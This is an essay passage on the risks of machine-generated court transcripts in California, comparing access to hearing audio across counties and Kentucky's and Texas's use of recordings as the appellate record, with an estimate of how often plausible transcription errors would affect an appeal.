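Some people would argue that a flawed machine transcript is worse than no transcript, because it looks complete and its fluent errors can mislead both lawyers and judges, who would notice a gap. The Los Angeles County Court Reporters Association raised part of this concern when the county's court first expanded recording, warning of "incomplete or inaccurate transcripts" in *Court Reporters Oppose LA Superior Court Efforts* (2024).

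A transcript that hides missing testimony can be worse for a defendant than one with a visible gap. In the Fifth Circuit, a defendant whose transcript is missing a day of testimony may get a new trial without proving any harm. If software had filled that day with plausible text from a failed recording, the same defendant would have to overcome the presumption that the transcript is correct.

Most of the Californians in the 2026 case are better off with a flawed transcript than with no record. Without a record, the court resolves the issue against them. A flawed transcript gives them at least some chance, and a recording lets them correct its errors. Their opponents, who won at trial, may prefer no record because they keep the judgment if nobody can review it.

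How good that chance is depends on the final error rate. Imagine an appeal that depends on ten answers of twelve words each, or 120 words. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, about 16 per cent of the software's errors were wrong words that changed the meaning but read well and sounded right. If errors fall independently and the same share applies, the chance of at least one such error in those answers is

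1 − (1 − 0.16 × error rate)^120

| Transcript | Error rate | Chance of a plausible, meaning-changing error in the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, meeting the English contract standard | 0.5% | About 9% |
| Unchecked draft | 5% | About 62% |

Neither figure is a forecast. Errors cluster, which lowers the chance that any particular passage contains one. But reviewers catch nonsense more easily than plausible errors, so plausible ones should make up a larger share of the errors in a checked transcript than in a draft. Many of these errors also wouldn't affect the legal issue. The difference between the rows is still large enough that a checked transcript would support most such appeals, while an unchecked draft would be a poor basis for deciding any of them.

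The California Supreme Court accepted the opposite argument, that a flawed transcript is far better than no record, which is the current situation for some hearings. But the court was deciding about recordings, which don't contain words that nobody spoke. Applying the argument to machine transcripts assumes that a person checks the text and that the parties can listen to the audio. Without the audio, an appellant with a wrong transcript may be almost as badly off as one with no record.

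That assumption doesn't hold everywhere in California. Sonoma County Superior Court's *For Hearings That Were Electronically Recorded* says that people can have a recording transcribed but can't have the audio. Solano County's court sells recordings and refers people to an outside company for transcripts, according to its *Electronic Recording Request* (2026). Alameda County Superior Court's *Audio Recordings of Proceedings* says that people can request the audio of certain hearings, including family and probate ones. In Los Angeles, the ordering page warns that recordings of family, probate and larger civil hearings, the ones the ruling was meant to help, may be unavailable or restricted. The page doesn't distinguish between strangers and the parties, who have a much stronger claim to listen.

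Someone in Solano can therefore buy the recording and check a doubtful answer against it, while someone in Sonoma has to trust the transcript or persuade a judge to intervene. The 2026 ruling guarantees both of them a record, but that record would be more useful if courts also gave the parties the audio.

### Making the recording the record

Kentucky's trial courts began using video as the official record in the 1980s. Appeal judges there receive the video, and lawyers cite the date and time on the recording instead of a page number. Because the video is the official record, a typing error in a transcript can't alter it. Courts also avoid the delay and cost of transcribing proceedings for every appeal.

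Much of that cost moves to the lawyers and judges. A five-day trial with five hours of testimony a day produces 25 hours of video. At 167 words a minute, that is about 250,000 words, which take just under 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three judges who went through everything would spend a total of 75 hours watching the video or 50 hours reading a transcript.

The real difference is probably larger, because judges seldom need the whole record. They can skim a transcript, search it for a name or put two witnesses' answers side by side, all of which is slow with video. Appellants' lawyers, however, have to look for errors throughout the trial. A public defender who has eight more hours of work on each five-day trial may take fewer cases or skip parts of the recording.

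Appeal judges in Texas also receive the recording of an electronically recorded hearing, but each side has to transcribe the passages it considers relevant and file them with its brief. The court presumes that the rest is irrelevant and has no duty to listen to it. This saves the judges a lot of time, but an error in a filed passage can still mislead them if the other side doesn't check it against the audio.

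Speech recognition suits both systems better than it suits certified transcripts. Software could produce a searchable text with a time beside each line, which judges and lawyers could use to find a passage in the recording and play it. Courts wouldn't need to certify the text as long as nobody relied on it for the exact words. An error could still cause a search to miss a passage, because a search for "not in the car" won't find a sentence if the software left out "not". But a lawyer who found the passage another way would hear the right words on the recording.

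Video also lets appeal judges see the witness's face and hear the witness's voice. That may help them understand a sarcastic answer, or a "yes" that sounds like a question. It could also tempt them to decide for themselves who was telling the truth, which is supposed to be the jury's job. Kentucky's judges have good reason to keep the traditional deference to juries, because it doesn't depend only on the jury having seen the witness.

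Appeal courts could start by keeping the written transcript for ordinary use and accepting a short audio clip whenever the parties disagree about a passage. Judges would spend minutes listening instead of days, and the recording would settle the dispute if the sound is clear. The Los Angeles court already provides a free copy of the audio to people who need it for certain petitions to its appellate department, according to For The Record.

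If the audio is unclear, the judges should write down what they hear before reading either side's version, so that a suggested phrase doesn't shape what they hear.
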